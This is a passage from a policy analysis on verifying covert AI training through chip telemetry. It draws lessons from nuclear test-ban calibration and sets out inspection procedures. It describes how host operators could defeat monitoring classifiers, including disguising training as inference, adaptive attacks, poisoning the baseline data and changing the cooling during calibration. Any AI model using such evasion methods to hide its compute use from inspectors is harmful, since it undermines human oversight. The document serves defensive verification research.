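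Transfer was much weaker when the data came from a single chip model. Accuracy stayed above 90 percent from one datacenter model to another, but often fell below 50 percent, no better than guessing, from a consumer model to a datacenter model. Rahman and Tajdari consider this irrelevant to governance because a regulator could collect data from many models, but it matters to anyone building a reference on a small budget. Rahman's planned sensor rig uses six consumer RTX 3090s, so its results will need checking on datacenter hardware.

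Classifier design can also reduce the site offset. The version that Rahman and Tajdari propose for deployment first determines whether a job is AI work, then whether it is training. The second step uses only the shape and rhythm of the readings, not the absolute levels of power and memory. If a facility's readings were 10 points low throughout, the result of that step would not change, although different cooling or scheduling might still alter the rhythm.

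### Detection of disguised training

Disguise causes the largest drop in performance. Rahman and Tajdari ran a five-round contest in which an evader invented new disguises and the defender retrained the classifier on them. The table gives the share of disguised training that the classifier detected, as a range where several disguises were of one kind.

| Kind of disguise | Classifier trained on undisguised work only | Classifier trained on other disguises, but not this one |
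|---|---|---|
| Changing how heavily the chip works | 6–96% | 59–100% |
| Reducing memory use or imitating non-AI work | 0–91% | 80–100% |
| Mixing training with inference | 52–60% | 87–100% |
| Combined disguises on one chip | 19–100% | 98–100% |
| Spreading training over several chips | 72–100% | 99.6–100% |
| Attacks designed with knowledge of the classifier's internals | not tested | 43–87% |

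Reference data containing only undisguised work would therefore make a classifier seem more reliable than it is, because a classifier that sorts ordinary jobs almost perfectly can miss a particular disguise every time. Once the classifier had been trained on examples of a disguise, it detected all of them, including the attacks in the last row.

Before that retraining, those attacks got up to 94 percent of their training past the version they were designed to defeat. Rahman and Tajdari call this round "a disaster scenario for governance", comparable to a developer stealing the regulator's classifier. Under a treaty, it would be closer to the normal situation. An inspectorate should plan around the figures of 43 to 87 percent, at least for small jobs on single chips.

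The host also acts after the reference is published, so it can study the reference, invent a disguise that is missing from it, and hold that disguise back until it matters. An inspectorate would need a permanent team to invent disguises of its own and keep adding them to the reference.

### From eight chips to several thousand

None of these experiments involved a cluster of connected machines. Training across thousands of chips relies on networks between machines, which produce different patterns from the links inside one machine. Rahman and Tajdari expect large runs to remain distinctive because they need so much communication. Their results on eight-chip machines give this some support, since training was easier to detect when it was spread over several chips. The expectation is reasonable, but nobody has yet tested it at data-center scale.

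The corpus is also smaller and more orderly than the data a real facility would produce. It holds about 117 chip-hours of recordings, and the average run lasted less than three minutes. A 5,000-chip data center accumulates 3.6 million chip-hours in a month, while users come and go, parts fail, software is updated and the weather changes. The researchers say they did not record several common kinds of work, including inference for many users at once and large data-processing pipelines. They also did not test evasion by someone who rewrites the low-level programs that control the chip, which a state would have the resources to do.

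Errors that are rare on one chip become frequent at this scale. Kimpson's detector, running continuously with a good baseline, raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours, which is an excellent result for a single chip. At the same rate, 5,000 chips would produce about 570 false alarms an hour. One alarm is too few to estimate a rate with any confidence, but a facility-wide monitor would clearly need a way to combine evidence from many chips. It would also need reference data from large clusters to show how the chips' readings vary together.

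### Detectors that learn one kind of work

A one-class detector works like an anomaly detector but can learn from any single activity. An inspectorate could choose AI training as that activity, and would then not need a baseline of the host's normal work.

*Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?* (2026) describes such a detector, which learned only from the power readings of one chip training Meta's Llama language models. In tests, readings from training Alibaba's Qwen models were close to the Llama reference. Readings from inference and from training ResNet-50, an image-recognition network, were farther away. Readings from BERT, a language model that learns by filling in missing words instead of predicting the next one, fell near the detector's boundary.

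If this holds more widely, a reference made with public models could help inspectors recognize secret ones. That would be useful because no host will hand over recordings of its best model in training. The BERT result means someone would still have to decide how much resemblance counts as training. The jobs were also all undisguised, and a host facing a detector that looks for resemblance to ordinary training would know to make its training look like something else.

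Some anomaly detectors need neither labels nor reference data. *Detecting Anomalies in Systems for AI Using Hardware Telemetry* (Chen, Qian and colleagues, 2025) describes one built to help cloud companies find faults without looking at customers' programs. It was studied on more than 30 AI applications, using machines that included a few V100 and H100 chips. Three statistical methods, including the Mahalanobis distance, compared each three-second window of telemetry with the rest of the same job and flagged roughly the most unusual 1 percent. The system found several configuration faults, and correcting one made training a DeepSeek language model about 6 percent faster.

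Chen and colleagues also found that repeated runs of a job left similar traces for 99.75 percent of the combinations of job and reading they checked. This is encouraging for building a reference, because recordings of a job are useful only if later runs of it look similar. But their detector could not replace a reference. It compares each job only with itself, so a covert training run that stays steady throughout would look normal. In a later version of the work, Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the method may miss inefficiencies present from the start.

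### Whether physics supplies a reference

Rahman and Tajdari argue that energy use imposes a limit evaders cannot get around. Inference consists only of forward passes, in which a model processes a piece of text and produces a prediction. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how each of the model's internal numbers should change and takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. For the same model, training on a token (a word or part of a word) therefore takes about three times as much computation as inference on a token, and no host can change this ratio by manipulating a baseline.

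The comparison holds per token, however, and a power meter does not count tokens. If k is the energy needed for one token of inference, I the number of inference tokens and T the number of training tokens, then

energy used = k × (I + 3T)

Suppose a site uses as much energy as 900 billion tokens of inference would require. It may have processed 900 billion tokens of inference, 300 billion tokens of training, or 600 billion of inference and 100 billion of training. A chip working at full power for an hour uses about the same energy for either job but processes fewer tokens when training. The host can therefore declare 900 billion tokens of inference when it served 600 billion and trained on 100 billion, without hiding any energy use.

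To expose this, the inspectorate needs a trusted count of the inference. Counting the text that leaves the site would help with a public chatbot, but less with AI agents that work for the operator, because most of the text they generate may never leave. The inspectorate also needs a good value for k, which changes with the model, the length of the requests and the number the chips handle together. If its estimate of k could be 20 percent too high, a host that honestly declared 600 billion tokens of inference could hide another 40 billion tokens of training, which would use a sixth of the site's energy.

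The factor of three also varies. Fine-tuning that leaves most of the model's weights unchanged can skip part of the backward pass, which brings the factor closer to two. In reinforcement learning, the model generates many answers and learns from those that score well, so much of the energy goes into inference that is part of training.

Rahman and Tajdari ran 286 configurations of non-training work on an H100 and calculated each one's arithmetic intensity, the number of operations a chip performs for each byte it moves to or from memory. About 35 percent of the configurations fell within the range of training. They conclude that a monitor has to follow how readings change over time.

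Physics is more useful for making disguise take extra power or time. On a desktop computer, Rahman and Tajdari compared the chip's own power readings with those of a meter at the wall socket. In ordinary AI and scientific work, the rest of the computer drew 68 to 80 watts. Under four families of disguise it drew 180 to 230 watts, because the main processor was working hard to manage the disguise. Gargiulo and Kulp found that their disguises slowed training by 28 to 69 percent compared with ordinary training of the whole model. That delay would be a problem for a state in a hurry, though a more patient one might accept it.

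Training must update the model, and Gargiulo and Kulp found that this step made training most recognizable. The update causes a brief dip in power that a fast external probe can detect. A rule based on this dip raised detection of the hardest disguise they tested from 48–88 percent to at least 98 percent. A host can make the dips shorter or rarer, but it cannot train without updates. The dip is a better physical clue for an inspectorate than total energy because using it requires no count of tokens. It does require a probe on the chip's power supply and recordings of the dip on each model of chip.

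### Learning from a little trusted data

An inspectorate will always have far less data of its own than the host can supply. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) studies how far a small trusted set can make a large untrusted one usable. In its semi-verified model, a learner receives n data points. An unknown fraction, α, comes from the genuine source, and an adversary may have chosen all the others. The learner also has a few points verified to come from the genuine source.

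Charikar and colleagues remove the usual requirement that most of the data be genuine by letting the learner give several answers. Bad data that resemble the genuine data can shift an estimate only a little, while bad data that differ greatly form a separate cluster. The learner can therefore produce a short list of candidate estimates, at least one of which will be close to the truth. The list's length is roughly proportional to 1/α, where α is the fraction of the data that is genuine. The learner then uses the verified points to identify a good estimate. The number of verified points required grows only with the logarithm of the list's length, so a handful may be enough.

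In the one-signal example, a quarter of the readings a host supplies might be honest and average 55, while the rest cluster around 80 and 95. The inspectorate cannot tell from these data alone which cluster represents normal work. A few verified readings near 55 would identify the honest cluster, and the inspectorate could then use the thousands of readings in it to learn the finer details of normal work.

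For an average, the guaranteed error is at most a constant times

σ × √( ln(2/α) / α )

where σ (sigma) limits how widely the genuine data scatter and ln is the natural logarithm. The theorem requires enough data for the number of signals, but beyond that point extra untrusted data do not reduce the bound. With σ at 5 points and α at one quarter, the expression comes to about 14 points, before multiplying by a constant that the theorem leaves unspecified. The gap between inference and training in the example is 25 points. The guarantee is impressive for data with hundreds of signals, where other methods may fail altogether, but it could still leave a host room to cheat.

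The assumptions are a bigger problem. Some of the untrusted data must be genuine, and Charikar and colleagues say that verified data cannot help if nothing is assumed about the rest. A host that shapes its whole calibration period can reduce α, the genuine fraction of the data, to zero. The theory is better suited to data pooled from many operators, because some of them are probably honest even if the inspectorate doesn't know which. But the operators' normal work would have to follow a common pattern, and data centers differ a good deal.

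The verified points must also come from the same source as the genuine data. Laboratory recordings fail this condition if the facility's readings are offset from the laboratory's. An offset of 25 points would put verified readings of honest inference in the wrong cluster and lead the inspectorate to choose the host's false baseline. American officials faced a similar problem in nuclear arms control, when measurements of explosions in Nevada proved a poor guide to the size of Soviet ones.

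## What calibration meant under the Threshold Test Ban Treaty

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1974, barred both countries from conducting underground nuclear weapon tests with yields above 150 kilotons. Yield is the energy an explosion releases, and a kiloton is roughly the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT. Both governments said they would observe the limit from March 1976, although the treaty did not enter into force until December 1990. For most of that time, the United States had no instruments near the Soviet test sites. It judged compliance from seismic waves recorded thousands of kilometers away, using a formula its analysts had fitted to explosions elsewhere.

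### From ground motion to yield

An underground explosion sends out P waves, which compress and stretch the rock as they pass, much as sound does to air. Analysts measured the largest swing in the first few seconds of a recording, corrected it for distance, and took its logarithm to get the magnitude. One extra unit of magnitude therefore means waves about ten times as large. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study by an agency that advised the US Congress, gives the general form of the formula linking magnitude to yield:

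M = A + B log Y + bias

M is the magnitude, averaged over many stations, and Y is the yield in kilotons. A is the magnitude of a one-kiloton explosion at the reference sites, and B is the rise in magnitude for each tenfold increase in yield. Analysts fitted both constants to American tests in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara, whose yields they knew. The government kept the values secret. The bias is the difference in magnitude between an explosion at the site under observation and one of equal yield at the reference sites.

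To estimate a yield, analysts turned the formula around:

log Y = (M − A − bias) / B

Leaving out the bias multiplies every estimate by 10^(bias/B). With a bias of 0.35 and an illustrative value of 0.8 for B, the multiplier is about 2.7, so a lawful 150-kiloton test would look like a test of about 410 kilotons.

### Hot rock under Nevada

Nevada lies in a geologically young region where the upper mantle, the layer beneath the Earth's crust, is unusually hot and may be partly molten. Hot rock absorbs much of the energy of P waves passing through it. The main Soviet test site, in eastern Kazakhstan, sits on old, cold rock that transmits them well, so an explosion there produced larger waves than an equal one in Nevada. The mantle under the French site in the Sahara resembled Nevada's, so the two reference sites agreed, and both led analysts to overestimate the size of explosions in Kazakhstan.

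The United States had evidence of the problem before it negotiated the treaty. In 1965 it conducted a nuclear test called LONGSHOT on an Alaskan island where the mantle is cooler than under Nevada. According to *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993), the announced yield was 80 kilotons, but the Nevada formula gave 300. Van der Vink had also directed the Office of Technology Assessment's study, so the two works are not independent accounts of the dispute that followed. Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that had set up seismic stations in the Soviet Union.

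Seismologists could estimate the bias without entering Soviet territory, because some waves travel along the Earth's surface and largely bypass the hot mantle. If P waves from Nevada are weak only because the mantle absorbs them, surface waves from the same explosions should not be weak. Researchers found that P-wave magnitudes, relative to surface-wave magnitudes, were 0.3 to 0.4 units lower in Nevada than at the Soviet sites. Measurements of heat flow and electrical conductivity also pointed to hot rock under the western United States. A correction of about 0.35 units fitted this evidence, but all of it was indirect.

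### The cautious correction and the accusations

When the limit took effect in 1976, the Air Force center that ran the American monitoring network began reporting Soviet tests well above 150 kilotons. The Carter administration protested privately, and the Soviet government rejected the charge. In 1977 the center's scientific reviewers agreed unanimously that the formula needed a bias correction. Van der Vink and Paine report that the reviewers then recommended only about half the correction the seismic data suggested, because they wanted to be fairly sure they would never underestimate the yield of a Soviet test.

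With the same illustrative slope, applying only half the correction would make every estimate about 65 percent too high, so a test at the limit would appear to be about 250 kilotons. The reviewers had accepted more false alarms to reduce the risk of missing a violation, which can be sensible. But they built this safety margin into the estimates themselves, so an official reading a list of yields could mistake it for evidence of cheating.

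The government enlarged the correction several times over the following decade, but from 1981 until 1990 the executive branch still repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations.

The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984), a paper from a conservative think tank that opposed ratification, treated the 1977 correction as an attempt to avoid confronting Moscow. It also made an argument that did not depend on the size of the bias, because tests at one site share the same bias and analysts can compare them without knowing their absolute yields. Soviet tests after 1978 appeared about twice as large as those of the previous two years. If the earlier tests had been at the limit, the later ones were near 300 kilotons. If the later ones were lawful, the Soviet Union had spent more than two years testing at less than half the permitted yield, which the foundation found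 hard to believe.

The ratio was sound, but the conclusion rested on a guess about Soviet behavior. The Office of Technology Assessment noted that the site had shown a similar pattern in the two years before the treaty, and reported speculation that the Soviet Union had moved its larger tests there from the Arctic. It also reported that about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974 had estimates above 150 kilotons if analysts used a bias smaller than 0.35, and that the same method put about as many American tests above the limit. With a bias of 0.35, the six largest explosions in Kazakhstan between 1976 and 1986 averaged 153 kilotons from P waves alone, and 150 with surface waves included where available. If a country tests repeatedly at the limit, about half its tests should read slightly above it.

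Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, likewise attributed the claims of cheating to failing to account properly for the differences between the test sites. The statistical evidence favors this view, although one Soviet explosion of independently known yield would have been stronger evidence than either side's reasoning about motives.

### Random and systematic error

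American officials described the accuracy of a yield estimate by an uncertainty factor. A factor of 2 means the true yield has a 95 percent chance of lying between half and twice the estimate. For an estimate of 150 kilotons, that range is 75 to 300 kilotons.

Defense Department witnesses told the Senate in 1987 that a Soviet test estimated at 150 kilotons might have been as large as 300. The Office of Technology Assessment objected that this made cheating sound much easier than it was. If the error varies randomly from one test to the next, a 300-kiloton explosion has about 1 chance in 40 of being estimated at 150 or less. The chance of estimates that low is 1 in 1,600 for two such explosions in a row and 1 in 64,000 for three. A cheating state would also have to consider that a 300-kiloton test might be estimated at 450.

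These odds do not apply to systematic error, because it is the same in every test. If American analysts had subtracted a bias that was 0.24 units too large, then with a slope of 0.8 they would have halved their estimate of every Soviet yield. Their estimates for 300-kiloton tests would have averaged 150 kilotons, however many tests there were. The Office of Technology Assessment acknowledged that most of the uncertainty about Soviet tests was systematic, because nobody had calibrated the site. The witnesses therefore had a better case than the long odds suggest. But the Soviet Union could have exploited the error only if it knew that the Americans were underestimating its yields, and the evidence suggests that the Americans were overestimating them.

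The distinction also determines what more data can do. If analysts combine Z independent methods, each with an uncertainty factor K, the combined factor is

F = e^(ln K / √Z)

Combining three methods that each estimate yield to within a factor of 2 reduces the uncertainty to a factor of 1.5, if their errors are independent. At the Nevada site, the uncertainty factor was 1.45 for P waves alone, 1.74 for Lg, a wave trapped in the Earth's crust, and 2.13 for a measure based on surface waves. A weighted average of all three had a factor of 1.33. The same combination would be less accurate in Kazakhstan, because averaging cannot remove an error in the bias.

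| Method for a Soviet test near 150 kilotons | Uncertainty factor | Range implied by an estimate of 150 |
|---|---|---|
| P waves only, site not calibrated | 2 | 75–300 |
| Several kinds of wave, site not calibrated | 1.6 to 1.5 | about 94–240 to 100–225 |
| Several kinds of wave, site calibrated | 1.3 | 115–195 |

A compute monitor has the same two kinds of error. Averaging a month of power readings removes most of the hourly scatter but not the site offset. The host can also exploit the offset more easily than the Soviet Union could, because it can run the same public workloads that the inspectorate ran, compare the results, and learn whether the reference is too high or too low.

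### What a false yield would have done

The treaty's negotiators had foreseen the need for calibration. The original protocol required each country, on ratification, to hand over geological data and the yields of two past tests from every geophysically distinct testing area. With a declared yield and the magnitude already recorded for that test, analysts could solve the formula for the bias:

bias = M − A − B log(declared yield)

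The United States did not ratify the treaty, however, and the exchange took place only in June 1988, more than twelve years after the limit took effect. During those years the US government complained that it could not measure Soviet tests accurately enough, but it did not use the procedure that might have improved its measurements.

There was a serious objection to that procedure, which was that the Soviet Union could lie. Substituting the formula for a false bias into the formula for a later yield gives

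estimated yield = true yield × (declared calibration yield / true calibration yield)

If the Soviet Union had declared a 200-kiloton test as 100, analysts would have attributed the extra magnitude to the rock and halved every later estimate. A 300-kiloton test would then have come out at exactly 150. Declaring a second yield would not have exposed the lie if both were false in the same proportion. The seismic readings would have been genuine, as in a shaped baseline, but one false yield would have led analysts to misinterpret them.

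The Heritage Foundation made this objection in 1984, warning that the exchange would "create a legitimized channel for Soviet misinformation". The Office of Technology Assessment, which was far more favorable to seismic monitoring, agreed on the central point. The treaty provided no independent way to check the declared yields, and many experts doubted the value of yields nobody could validate.

Outside knowledge would have limited how far the Soviet Union could understate the calibration yields without arousing suspicion. With a slope of 0.8, understating them by half would have raised the apparent bias from 0.35 to about 0.6, well above the 0.3 to 0.4 that seismologists expected from the surface waves. Understating them by 10 or 20 percent would have been much harder to distinguish from ordinary uncertainty, but the Soviet Union would have gained much less.

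### Measuring the explosion on site

The Reagan administration's answer was a technique called CORRTEX. A crew drills a second hole about ten meters from the one holding the bomb and lowers an electrical cable into it. When the bomb explodes, the expanding shock wave crushes the cable and short-circuits it at a point that moves toward the surface. By sending pulses down the cable and timing their return, the equipment tracks the shock wave for a few thousandths of a second. A larger explosion drives it outward faster. For the early part of the expansion, American scientists had fitted the formula

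R = a × W^(1/3) × (t / W^(1/3))^b

R is the radius of the shock wave in meters, W is the yield in kilotons, and t is the time since detonation in milliseconds. The constants a and b are about 6.29 and 0.475. At a given moment the estimated yield is therefore proportional to R raised to the power 5.7, and a 1 percent error in the radius changes that estimate by about 6 percent. For a test near 150 kilotons, misplacing the cable by one meter would shift the estimate by about 50 kilotons.

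CORRTEX also needed an outside reference. Its formula came from explosions in the kinds of rock where the United States had tested, mostly in Nevada. The formula worked because, for a short interval, the shock wave expands at similar rates in those rocks. For Piledriver, an American test in granite, it gave almost exactly the announced 62 kilotons. For one small explosion in loose sediment, it gave only about 60 percent of the true yield. The inspecting side therefore had to examine the rock at each site before relying on the result.

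The administration wanted to use CORRTEX on every test above 50 kilotons. It argued that an uncertainty factor of 2 was too loose for a treaty on which national security depended, and predicted in 1986 that CORRTEX would achieve a factor of 1.3 at Soviet sites. It said that Americans would measure the explosions directly with their own equipment and would not have to trust a Soviet declaration. Robert Barker, who led the American side in the testing negotiations, told the Senate that seismologists had "no hard data" on Soviet explosions and were extrapolating from tests and rock far away. That was a fair criticism, given what had happened with the Nevada formula.

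Critics replied that the prediction rested on only four trials in Nevada with the cable in a separate hole, and that with CORRTEX, as with seismology, yield was inferred from the movement of rock. The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that seismic methods would also measure yield to within a factor of 1.3 once the site had been calibrated. Seismic methods would cover every test, whereas CORRTEX required a foreign crew to spend perhaps ten weeks at the site before each one. The Office proposed using CORRTEX to measure a few calibration explosions and then relying on seismology.

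Some critics also suspected the administration's motives, because CORRTEX cannot detect a secret test and so could not help verify a complete ban. Van der Vink and Paine quote a former Pentagon official who wrote in 1988 that some in the government saw these limitations as "virtues", since discussing them would use up time. They also report that the White House rejected a congressional plan for 12 seismic stations in the Soviet Union while complaining that seismologists lacked Soviet data. Their account is partisan, but the official they quote himself opposed the test ban. These suspicions do not affect the technical argument for measuring some explosions on site, which both camps accepted.

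### The Joint Verification Experiment

In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union each let the other measure one of its nuclear explosions from beside the hole. The first test was in Nevada and the second in Kazakhstan, on September 14. Seismologists also recorded both, so for the first time the United States had a Soviet explosion whose yield it had measured itself and whose magnitude it knew. It could now estimate the bias without relying on a Soviet declaration, and check the yields the Soviet Union had handed over in June. Sykes and Ekstrom (1989), in *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations*, combined P waves and surface waves to estimate the Soviet explosion at 113 kilotons, using calibration curves that predated it.

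CORRTEX put the yield of the American explosion at 155 to 163 kilotons, above the limit, according to press reports that van der Vink and Paine cite. The Soviet news agency TASS announced that Soviet seismologists had measured it at 140, using the remote methods the administration had dismissed. The State Department said the test complied with the treaty, and the readings are consistent with that. The highest figure is 16 percent above 140, within the 30 percent margin of error that the administration claimed for CORRTEX. But the administration had treated high seismic readings as signs of a "likely" Soviet violation, and now had the embarrassment of explaining a high reading from its own test. The two governments had agreed in the 1970s to tolerate one or two slight, unintended breaches a year, which is a sensible provision for any limit on something inspectors can measure only approximately.

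Outsiders could check little of this, because the US government would not release the yield of the Soviet explosion or of the five past tests the Soviet Union had declared. In 1989, however, a Soviet journal published the yields of many earlier explosions. Four of them could be compared with Lg waves recorded in Norway, and all four agreed within a factor of 1.3. This supports the precision of seismic methods, though four points are few. It is a weak test of honesty, because the points would have fitted a line equally well if the published figures had understated every yield by the same proportion. Only an independently measured explosion could reveal such an understatement.

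The treaty finally entered into force with a new protocol that combined the two approaches. Either side could use shock-wave measurements, seismic stations in the other's territory, or both on any test with a planned yield above 50 kilotons. If a country carried out fewer than two such tests in any of the first five years, the other could still take shock-wave measurements at two of its largest tests. If a bomb was installed in an unusual way that might distort the shock wave, the inspecting side could demand a reference test in a standard layout, measure it, and compare the seismic readings from the two tests. The last Soviet test took place in October 1990, seven weeks before the treaty entered into force, so the Americans never used these rights on a Soviet test.

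### What carries over to data centers

An inspectorate could measure its site offset in much the same way, by having a known job run at the facility and comparing the readings with those from its own machines. This would be easier than calibrating a test site in one respect, because the inspectorate could supply a public AI model without revealing secrets. The Office of Technology Assessment considered letting the monitoring country supply the calibration bombs, which would have made the declared yield unnecessary, but doing so risked revealing weapon designs.

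It should also report its best estimate of the offset separately from any safety margin. A treaty body that wants to guard against misses can openly set a stricter alarm threshold, which the parties can then debate. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) warns that domestic opponents of an AI agreement could use any remaining uncertainty to demand more assurance. The test ban debate followed this pattern for most of a decade. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) observes that the main obstacles to robust nuclear verification were political, so a better sensor might not have ended the debate sooner.

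A later calibration can correct old readings. Once the United States knew the bias in Kazakhstan, it could recalculate the yield of every test it had recorded there. The Office of Technology Assessment noted that a government with past violations to hide would therefore have had little reason to offer calibration. An inspectorate that archived its raw telemetry could also recalculate its old readings, provided the facility had not changed in the meantime.

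The analogy begins to fail at that condition. Measuring the rock under Kazakhstan did not change it, and a calibration stayed valid as long as testing remained within the same geological area. The Soviet Union could still alter the signal, for instance by muffling it with a large cavity around the bomb. But most experts thought this impractical above 10 kilotons, and the 1990 protocol required special agreement for any test above 35 kilotons in a large cavity.

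A data center's operator can change its site offset in an afternoon by adjusting the cooling, the chips' clock speeds or the software. In the earlier example, the laboratory's threshold was 67.5 percent of rated power. If the host ran its pumps and fans unnecessarily hard while inspectors measured the known job, raising every reading by 15 points, the inspectors would move the threshold to 82.5 percent. Once the host returned the cooling to normal, training at 80 percent would go unnoticed in 69 percent of hours. The calibration would be false even though the inspectors had chosen the job and read the meter themselves.

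In AI compute inspection, the host can also change the activity it is hiding. Unless it is muffled, a 300-kiloton explosion in a given place shakes the ground the same way whatever the bomb's design. A training run has no such fixed signature, because the host can slow it down or mix it with inference. The Americans were also converting one physical quantity into another, and never had to ask the Soviet Union what its normal behavior looked like. The test ban is therefore good evidence that inspectors can measure an offset without trusting the host's figures, but almost no evidence about whether they can learn a facility's ordinary workload when the host is choosing that workload to mislead them.

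## Calibrating the monitor inside the facility

To measure the site offset, an inspectorate needs challenge workloads, which are known jobs that it chooses and arranges to run on the host's machines. Nobody has yet calibrated a compute monitor this way, but nuclear inspectors have long done similar work, and researchers have tried some of the steps on single chips. The table sets out a possible procedure and the basis for each step.

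| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| 1. Install sealed sensors and start recording | Established practice in nuclear plants |
| 2. Draw machines at random from a complete list that the host has already handed over | Random selection is established in nuclear inspection; applying it to computer clusters is an inference |
| 3. Run challenge workloads on those machines | Researchers have tried simple versions on single chips |
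| 4. Include known prohibited training, both plain and disguised, as a positive control | Kimpson tried this on one chip |
| 5. Run the same jobs on reference machines | An inference from the calibration of nuclear test sites |
| 6. Estimate the site offset and adjust the alarm threshold | Standard statistics, untried for this purpose |
| 7. Repeat some of the jobs later without warning | Short-notice checks are established in nuclear plants; applying them to chips is an inference |

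### How nuclear inspectors calibrate tanks

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear plants, faced a similar task at a plant in Rokkasho, northern Japan, built to extract plutonium from 800 tons of used reactor fuel a year. Much of the plutonium moves through the plant dissolved in liquid, and inspectors use pressure readings inside each tank to estimate how much liquid it holds. To calibrate each tank, a crew adds known amounts of liquid, records the pressure after each addition, and fits a curve that converts pressure into volume. If the curve is wrong, later estimates of the plutonium in that tank will be wrong too.

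Ehinger and Johnson (2009), in *Lessons Learned in International Safeguards*, report that the operator had to calibrate hundreds of tanks, of which the IAEA considered a little under 100 relevant to its inspections. For the less important of these, the IAEA fitted its own curves to the operator's measurements. For more important tanks, inspectors watched at least one complete calibration and recorded the data independently. For the most important, they fully inspected three. Ehinger and Johnson call the work "cumbersome, slow, and resource intensive".

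Tests before the plant opened revealed a serious fault in the tank where the operator would make the first accurate measurement of the dissolved fuel. Air was collecting under protective sheaths around the measuring tubes and distorting the pressure readings. The operator cut the sheaths away at the IAEA's request and at great expense.

An AI inspectorate could grade machines in the same way. It might accept the host's own measurements for storage servers, witness one set of runs on racks that only serve small models, and carry out three full sets on clusters with the fast networks that large training runs need. It would have to repeat the work more often, because operators regularly replace chips and update software, while a tank sealed in a concrete cell changes little from year to year.

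Ehinger and Johnson also advise that the IAEA should normally withhold its measurements from both the operator and the state until the operator has declared its own, since the operator might adjust its declaration to match. A compute host should likewise submit its readings for each challenge workload before it sees the inspectorate's.

### Sensors the host cannot quietly alter

The IAEA's *International Safeguards in the Design of Reprocessing Plants* (2019) lists enclosures that show signs of tampering, cameras, encryption, and comparisons between independent sources as ways to protect measurements. It also advises giving inspectors the chance to be present when an operator's instruments are calibrated, and mentions portable pressure gauges for calibrating tanks. The equivalent for a data center would be a portable power meter that inspectors bring and connect beside the permanent one.

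Comparing readings from different instruments can reveal tampering that a seal misses. If the meters on the racks and cooling equipment add up to 8 megawatts while the meter on the building's supply shows 9, the difference needs an explanation. At an earlier plant in Karlsruhe, Germany, inspectors used the operator's own chart recorders on 25 tanks. The recorders had no protection against tampering, but Ehinger and Johnson say that falsifying several of them consistently would have taken great effort. It would take less effort in a data center, where one program could alter thousands of digital readings at once. The inspectorate therefore needs at least some instruments of its own.

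### Estimating the site offset

Suppose the inspectorate runs n different jobs, each once at the facility and once on reference machines. For job i, the paired difference is

dᵢ = reading at the facility − reading on the reference machine

The estimated site offset is the average of these differences. Its standard error, which measures how far the estimate is likely to be from the true average, is

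standard error = s / √n

where s is the standard deviation of the differences. If s is 4 percentage points of rated power, 16 pairs give a standard error of 4 / √16 = 1 point. Halving that to half a point would take 64 pairs.

In the earlier example, with inference at 55 percent and training at 80 percent, the monitor used the laboratory's threshold of 67.5 percent and missed 31 percent of training hours at a facility that read 10 points lower. Suppose the 16 pairs give an average difference of −10 points. The inspectorate lowers the threshold to 57.5 percent, and if the estimate is right, the monitor misses 0.6 percent of training hours. If the true offset is −12 points, two standard errors from the estimate, it still misses only 1.8 percent. Sixteen pairs are enough here, provided that the host has not interfered.

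The estimate is so precise because the inspectorate runs the same jobs in both places. Power varies from job to job, perhaps with a standard deviation of 12 points. If the inspectorate ran 16 jobs at the facility and 16 unrelated ones in its laboratory, the standard error of the difference would be √(12²/16 + 12²/16), or about 4.2 points. Comparing each job with itself removes most of the job-to-job variation from the difference.

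The formula assumes that the pairs are independent and represent the whole facility. Sixteen runs on one rack in one afternoon might also give a standard error of 1 point, but the result would apply only to that rack on that afternoon. The inspectorate should spread the runs over different racks, days and hours. This is one reason to draw machines at random.

The offset may also depend on the type of work. Suppose readings at the facility are 6 points low for inference and 12 points low for training. If 12 of the 16 jobs are inference, the average offset is −7.5 and the threshold becomes 60. Training at this facility averages 68, so the monitor misses about 5.5 percent of it. A threshold midway between the facility's own averages of 49 and 68 would miss 2.9 percent. The challenge workloads should include enough of both kinds for the inspectorate to estimate the two offsets separately.

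No calculation on these pairs will reveal a steady deception, such as the extra cooling that added 15 points to every reading in the earlier example. The estimate would be wrong by 15 points, but the standard error would still be 1 point.

### How many random checks are enough

Inspectors can also examine random hours of the baseline period. They might visit a rack, confirm that the machines match the list, compare the job running there with the host's declaration, and look at the cooling settings. If a fraction f of the hours is shaped, one random check misses the shaped hours with probability 1 − f. The chance that at least one of m checks lands on a shaped hour is

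1 − (1 − f)^m

With 5 percent of the hours shaped and 59 checks, this is 1 − 0.95^59, or about 95 percent.

| Share of hours shaped | Checks needed for a 95% chance of hitting one |
|---|---|
| 20% | 14 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |

Contaminating even 5 percent of the baseline is enough to weaken detection. In the monitor that sets its threshold from the average and standard deviation of the host's data, heavy jobs in 5 percent of the baseline hours would raise the threshold from 70 to about 78, and 38 percent of training hours would then go undetected. Kimpson's detector missed all the training in one disguised run after a similar share of contamination.

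The formula holds only if the inspectorate chooses the hours independently and at random, and the host can neither predict a check nor stop the shaping before inspectors arrive. Fifty-nine checks during one announced visit would not meet these conditions. The formula applies whether the host shapes one long block or scattered hours, as long as the inspectorate draws from the whole period.

Inspectors must also recognize an hour that the host has shaped. If they do so with probability q, the chance of at least one detection in m random checks is 1 − (1 − qf)^m, where f is the share of hours that are shaped. When f is 5 percent and q is one half, 59 checks give a 78 percent chance, and reaching 95 percent takes 119. If the host shapes its baseline with ordinary lawful jobs, q may be close to zero. Random checks are much more useful against deceptions that leave evidence, such as false labels,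 substituted machines, missing records and altered cooling.

False alarms also accumulate. If a check wrongly flags an honest hour 2 percent of the time, 59 checks at an honest facility have a 70 percent chance of producing at least one false finding. Inspectors who find a single suspicious hour should therefore run more checks before making an accusation.

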